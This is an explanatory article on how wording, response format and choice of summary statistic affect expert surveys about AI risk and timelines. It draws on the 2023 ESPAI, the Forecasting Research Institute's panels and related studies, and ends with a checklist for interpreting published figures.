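An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity to readers of the announcement, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts had already thought carefully about the risks, so the question would influence them less, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

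This seems likely, but the first reason applies less well to the ESPAI, because many of its participants had hardly thought about the subject. Their views on extinction may be no more settled than the graduates'.

One reader replied that experts could be much less affected and still give completely different answers. The effect on the graduates was so large that even a fraction of it would matter. The table shows how many orders of magnitude a median of 5% would fall if AI researchers were less affected. With half the graduates' effect, for example, it would fall by about 2.9 orders of magnitude instead of 5.8.

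| Size of the effect compared with the graduates' | How many times lower | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 4 | 1.3% |
| One-quarter | 28 | 0.18% |
| Half | 775 | 0.006% |
| The same | 600,000 | 1 in 12 million |

If the effect were a tenth as large, the median researcher would still see a risk that most governments would take seriously. The risk would be about 1 in 15,000 with half the effect, and it would then be hard to claim that a typical AI researcher sees a real chance of extinction. No published study shows which row is closest. By September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the 1-in-X format on experts or superforecasters, and in October 2025 Grace still knew of only the one study.

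The superforecasters' answers suggest that the last row is wrong, at least for them. They answered in percentages, yet their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. People who give answers like that don't need a list of rare events to prompt them to consider small probabilities, but AI researchers haven't had the same practice at forecasting.

### Other ways to ask

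*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, because percentages would need decimals, but advises against comparing risks in the form "1 in X". Readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A survey respondent asked to fill in X could make the same mistake and enter a larger number for a greater risk. Asking for "X in 10 million" would avoid this, but 5% would then be 500,000 in 10 million, which might look alarming enough to lower people's answers.

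A respondent could also narrow the answer down in stages. In a reply to Morris, Stan Pinsent suggests first asking whether the chance is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, and then asking for a more exact figure. This makes it as easy to choose a tiny probability as a moderate one. But the surveyor has to decide where the list of ranges stops, and people may be drawn to the middle options or, like some of Karger's respondents, to the lowest one. The surveyor could measure how much the stopping point affects answers by varying it randomly.

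Another option, which the institute has considered, is to ask people whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, that of being struck by lightning. People wouldn't have to give a number, but one comparison gives only a rough idea of what someone thinks, and a series of them would work much like a list of reference events.

For the ESPAI, the two-step method from the swine flu study looks the most practical. Everyone would give a percentage as before, so the results would remain comparable with those from earlier years. Those who answered 1% or less would then choose from finer options, and those who answered 50% would say whether they meant an even chance or had no idea. These follow-ups wouldn't identify people who answered 5% to mean "very unlikely". To find out how common such answers are, AI Impacts could show a random group the list of rare events before the extinction question,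 leaving the percentage format unchanged.

The Forecasting Research Institute could run the same test on its regular panel. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. Giving each group both formats, with and without the list, would show directly whether expertise makes people's answers less sensitive to the format.

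None of this would show which answers are most accurate. To test accuracy, researchers need to ask about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. In 2024, Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low-probability forecasts, and according to Karger, answers from the first few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. But a method that works for bee stings may not work for human extinction from AI, because people can judge how common bee-sting deaths are by how often they have heard of one, and they have no such experience of extinction.

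## Testing the wording and reporting the result

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against a track record, but surveyors can find out how people understand a question before sending it to thousands of respondents. An inexpensive way to do this is a think-aloud interview, in which a test respondent takes the survey while explaining what they think each question means and how they choose an answer. AI Impacts tests ESPAI questions this way, and Grace and colleagues interviewed AI researchers and students while writing the new questions for the 2023 survey.

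### What interviews can find

An interviewer testing the value question would want to know whether people read the percentages as chances or as amounts of good and harm, and how they classify a dictatorship that lasts for centuries. Letting people explain their answers is better than asking whether "extremely bad" includes dictatorships, because asking would suggest the idea to them.

A few interviews are enough to find common misunderstandings. If one person in ten misreads a question, 15 interviews have a 79% chance of including at least one person who misreads it, and 30 interviews have a 96% chance. But interviews are a poor way to measure how common a misunderstanding is. If two people out of 15 misread the question, the true share could be from about 2% to 40%. People probably also read more carefully with an interviewer listening than when hurrying through a survey for $50.

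Some mistakes show up only in the answers. In 2023, 206 participants, or about 7% of those who answered timing questions, gave a lower probability that AI would have reached a milestone by a later date than by an earlier one. This is impossible, because a milestone reached by 2033 has also been reached by 2043. In other answers, 67 of these people gave probabilities for three dates that added up to 100%. They had probably divided 100% among the dates, as people are meant to do with the five categories in the value question. Grace and colleagues excluded all these answers.

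These mistakes showed up because the answers broke a rule. The form for the value question didn't accept invalid answers, so a misunderstanding there wouldn't show up in the data. We also can't rely on people to report their own confusion, because people who misread a question usually think they have understood it. The concern ratings had an "I don't understand" option, and at most 22 of about 1,345 people chose it for any scenario.

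### How many people a split-sample test needs

If interviews suggest that a wording causes problems, a split-sample test can measure how much it changes the answers. The surveyor randomly gives each person one of two wordings, which should differ in only one respect, and compares the two groups' answers.

The surveyor should also decide in advance which statistic to compare. Someone who chooses among a mean, a median and several thresholds after seeing the results can easily find one that differs by chance. AI Impacts registered its 2023 survey and analysis plan beforehand, which makes such selection easier to notice.

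Suppose that removing "e.g. human extinction" would raise the share of researchers who give "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance from 38% to 45%. We want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) with a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when the wording has no effect. With shares p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed for each wording is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

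The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here that gives

n = 7.84 × (0.2356 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0049 ≈ 773

So the test needs about 770 people per wording. At the ESPAI's 15% response rate, that means inviting about 5,100 researchers for each. The same reasoning shows what the ESPAI's own groups could detect:

| Comparison | Group sizes | Difference it has an 80% chance of detecting |
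|---|---|---|
| Extinction in general and through loss of control, 2022 | 149 and 162 | 16 points |
| Extinction through loss of control and within 100 years, 2023 | 661 and 655 | 8 points |
| Extinction in general and through loss of control, 2023 | 1,321 and 661 | 7 points |
| Value question, if AI Impacts had split the 2023 sample in half | 1,352 and 1,352 | 5 points |

With groups the size of those in 2022, a test would miss a seven-point difference about three times out of four. The 2023 sample was large enough to test three wordings of the value question for a difference of that size. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample required, so AI Impacts would need about 3,100 people per wording to tell 38% from 41.5%, which is more than answered the whole 2023 survey.

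The wording may have an effect even if a test finds no significant difference. If both groups of 770 came out at 38%, the true difference could still be up to about five points in either direction.

Surveyors may hesitate to change a question because a change makes the results harder to compare with earlier years. For instance, the timing question about HLMI covers the next 40 years, while the other timing questions cover the next 50. The difference began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts has kept it for consistency. Surveyors can avoid this problem by splitting the sample and giving one group the old wording and the other the new. AI Impacts did this with two questions in 2023.

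### How far wording moved the timing forecasts

The ESPAI's timing questions show how much wording can change the answers of a single population. As mentioned earlier, the 50% point for HLMI was 34 years away when the survey fixed the years and asked for probabilities, but only 17 when it fixed the probabilities and asked for years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers before any processing:

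| Event | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outdo humans at all tasks (HLMI) | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Machines outdo humans in all occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

When respondents were given fixed years and asked for probabilities, the dates by which HLMI had a 10% and a 50% chance of arriving were both twice as far away. Grace and colleagues don't explain this. One possible explanation is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will get that high. People can answer "never", but that may feel like refusing to answer. With fixed years, they can easily express doubt by giving a low probability for the next 20 years.

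The gap between tasks and occupations was even larger. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Besides the earlier explanations (physical work, adoption and thinking about particular occupations first), Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI group had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the occupations group may have allowed for a war or some other disaster.

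The possibility of a major disruption to science can't account for much of the gap. When researchers were asked about fixed years, the median answers were a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of full automation within 50. A researcher who gave these answers and thought the two events were the same would have to put the chance of a major disruption at 80% or more, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 10%, and hardly anyone thinks disruption is that likely in the next few decades.

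Randomly assigning respondents to four groups could help separate the other explanations. Two groups would forecast tasks and two would forecast occupations. In each pair, one group would first consider truck drivers, surgeons and the other examples. If considering the examples made the task forecasts decades later, the examples would probably explain much of the gap.

AI Impacts also asked participants what fraction of the way to human-level ability their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years until human-level performance. The direct questions gave 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations.

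These differences are larger than some changes in opinion that made the news. Between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. Asking about fixed years instead of fixed probabilities made a difference of 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks made a difference of 69. The shift between surveys probably still reflects a real change in opinion, because the wording stayed the same and the forecasts for both tasks and occupations moved earlier. The direction of a change between surveys is therefore more reliable than the forecast dates, which depend on the wording.

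### Is one of the formats better?

In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared two similar formats with 1,147 people recruited online. In one question, participants forecast the dollar-rouble exchange rate for 31 May 2024. In the probability format, they divided 100% among five ranges of values. In the quantile format, which resembles the ESPAI's fixed probabilities, they gave the values that the rate had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding.

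Each person answered two sets of questions in the first survey and again in the fifth, with the formats swapped. Accuracy in the first survey correlated more strongly with accuracy in the fifth under the quantile format (0.58) than under the probability format (0.26), so the quantile format was better at identifying good forecasters. But it confused some people, who gave values that fell when they should have risen, or that rose and then fell.

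This is only weak evidence for the ESPAI's fixed-probabilities version. A format can be good at ranking people by skill while pushing everyone's answers in the same direction, like a bathroom scale that adds three kilos to everybody. Zhu and colleagues also scored the two formats with different formulas, which may account for some of the difference.

The quantile format doesn't suit most questions about outcomes, because outcomes such as extinction either happen or don't. AI Impacts could ask for the year by which the risk of extinction reaches 5%, but someone who thinks the total risk is 1% couldn't name a year. The value question already uses something close to the probability format, with labels in place of ranges.

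### How the analysis changes the date

Reducing thousands of separate forecasts to a single date requires choosing how to combine them. Grace and colleagues take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year and report tasks and occupations separately. Adamczewski takes the median for each year and combines the two questions with equal weight.

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
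|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, using the mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, using the mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, using the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His 50% date for occupations is six years earlier than the published one.)

The 2843 date results from averaging the forecasts. Most respondents' forecasts make full automation nearly certain by 2500, but a minority still give it a low probability, which keeps the mean below 80% for centuries. The median reaches 80% as soon as half of the forecasts do. The mean can also be misleading in the middle of the range. For 2080 and 2100, many occupation forecasts are close to 0% and many others are close to 100%, so a mean near 50% describes few people's views.

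Adamczewski has very little confidence that using the median is an improvement, although it changes the results a lot. He is more confident in replacing the curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three answers, which often can't pass through all three points. For one respondent, the fitted curve turned a 90% chance within 150 years into 99.98%. Adamczewski's curves match every answer exactly, but using them barely changed the overall forecast.

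He combines tasks and occupations because he expects people to spread a single number whatever the surveyors do. Among 20 academic articles that cited the survey, he found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, which is the earlier one, and one gave both.

That is a real problem, but 2073 is a compromise between answers that differ by decades, and it hides the disagreement. Whether it seems early or late also depends on which date a reader had heard before. A post about the reanalysis is titled *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, which is right for someone who had heard 2047 but wrong for someone who had heard 2116. Giving both of those dates takes only a few more words. AI Impacts did something similar when it summarised the change since 2022 as a drop of "1-5 decades", with the low end from the question about tasks and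 the high end from the question about occupations.

Adamczewski's best suggestion is to show how much the forecasts vary. In his combined analysis, the median forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but the middle half of forecasts runs from 1% to 60%. He acknowledges that part of this range comes from the different wordings, so one could reasonably conclude that experts' opinions are unstable rather than that they disagree.

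### What this means for outcome questions

The researchers who gave these dates also answered the value question, so we shouldn't assume their training protects them from framing effects. A median of 5% from a single untested wording could easily have been 3% or 10% with another, so small differences between surveys with different wordings mean very little.

But we can't conclude that the 5% is wrong by a factor of two just because the dates were. Unlike dates, probabilities have an upper limit, and respondents to the value question assume that HLMI will exist, so when they expect it matters less. We also can't infer the direction of any error from the timing results, which are no more evidence that 5% is too high than that it is too low.

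The three versions of the extinction question got fairly similar answers, with medians of 5% or 10%. This comparison is some evidence that the wording had little effect, but it doesn't test the response format, because all three versions asked for a percentage. The timing forecasts doubled when the format changed, and the effect of changing the format was far larger in the odds experiment with college graduates.

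The answers are sensitive to wording, but they also reflect something stable, even if we don't know how well the percentages express it. Where AI Impacts repeated an extinction question, the mean moved by about one percentage point or less between 2022 and 2023, although most of the participants were different people.

### One set of answers, several headlines

A surveyor who has chosen the wording well can still mislead readers with the choice of summary statistic. Imagine ten researchers who give these probabilities for an extremely bad outcome:

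0%, 0%, 0%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 40%

They are a fair miniature of the 2023 sample, with a median of 5%, a mean of 9.1% and four people out of ten at 10% or more. All of these headlines about them would be accurate:

| Headline | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Typical AI researcher sees a 5% chance of disaster | Median |
| AI researchers put the chance of disaster at 9% | Mean |
| Four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster | Share at 10% or more |
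| Four in ten AI researchers see almost no chance of disaster | Share at 1% or less |
| Only one in ten AI researchers sees more than a 25% chance of disaster | Share above 25% |

The most worried researcher's answer of 40% contributes 4 of the 9.1 percentage points in the mean. If that answer were 90%, the mean would rise to 14.1%, but the median and all the shares in the table would stay the same. The share at 10% or more depends heavily on people who answer exactly 10%. With "more than 10%" in the headline, the share would be two in ten.

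The mean barely reflects differences between small probabilities. If one researcher answers 10% and another 1%, their mean is 5.5%. If the second answers 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, even though that answer is a tenth as large. Adamczewski discusses an alternative, the geometric mean of odds, which would fall from 3.2% to 1.0% in this example. But a single answer of 0 makes that average 0 for the whole group, however high the other answers are, so it wouldn't work for the ESPAI.

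The right statistic depends on what the reader wants to know. The mean is useful for calculating expected harm, if we give every respondent equal weight. The median better describes a typical researcher. To test the claim that nobody in AI worries about extinction, we need the share above some threshold, which the surveyor should choose before seeing the data. If there is only room for two numbers, the median and the share at 10% or more give a reasonable idea of the middle and the spread.

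Reporting more than one statistic also helps readers catch mistakes. Grace and colleagues' January 2024 preprint reports that 71% of participants who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave "extremely bad" a probability above 10%. Another table gives a median of 5% for those who had thought more. If the two tables cover the same people, as they seem to, at least one of the figures must be wrong, because a group in which 71% answer above 10% has a median above 10%. The group's median for extinction was 9%, compared with 5% for participants who had thought little about the subject, so the claim that those who had thought more are more worried may well be right even if the 71% figure is wrong.

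### When the reported figure isn't the one people gave

One news report on the 2023 ESPAI mistook the median probability of 5% for the share of researchers who thought AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines that Scientific American describes at least treated the 5% as a probability. If only 5% of researchers had thought AI could wipe out humanity and the rest had ruled it out, the median would have been 0, but 58% of participants gave "extremely bad" at least a 5% chance. The mistake makes worried researchers look rare, and readers may also assume those researchers are convinced that AI will kill everyone.

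Experts in forecasting can make a similar mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions about AI. In one question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description at that time as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's prediction for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

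A post from November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, explains why it is wrong to read the panellists' predictions of vote shares as probabilities. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panellist who answers 30% could be almost sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow progress", or only slightly more confident than not.

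We can't convert the 23% into a chance of rapid progress without knowing how well panellists expect the panel to judge. Suppose a panellist's answer is the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid", averaged over the possible futures. If they think everyone will choose "rapid" after rapid progress and nobody will otherwise, an answer of 23% means a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if they expect 60% of the panel to choose it after rapid progress and 20% otherwise, the same answer means a 7.5% chance, because 0.075 × 60% + 0.925 × 20% = 23%.

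The institute asked the question this way so that it could reward accurate predictions. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count how many panellists say it was. One of the report's authors at first defended presenting the results as probabilities for this reason. But a question that is good for scoring forecasters may not measure what readers want to know. By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panellists that the average expert expects to choose rapid progress. The institute could also have asked directly for the probability of each scenario and used the question about the panel only for scoring.

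The post also criticises the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow-progress scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and panellists had no option for slower progress. The report's author replied that the wording "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the scenario no longer looks very ambitious. But a panellist who expected AI to stall had no way to show it, and starting the scale so high may have influenced other panellists' answers.

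### A checklist for published figures

Most of these mistakes are easy to spot if we know what respondents saw. The table shows eight checks applied to the ESPAI's 5% figure from the value question.

| Check | What to ask | The ESPAI's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Is it a probability, a share of people or a rating? | A probability |
| Condition | What did respondents have to assume? | That HLMI will exist at some point |
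| Event | What exactly counts? | An "extremely bad" overall impact on humanity |
| Time limit | By when? | No date, only "in the long run" |
| Example | Did the question suggest a particular outcome? | Yes, human extinction |
| Response format | How did people answer? | They divided 100% among five categories |
| Sample | Who answered, and when? | 2,704 authors from six AI venues in October 2023, in a survey with a 15% response rate |
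| Summary statistic | Is it a median, a mean or a share above a threshold? | A median; the mean was 9% |
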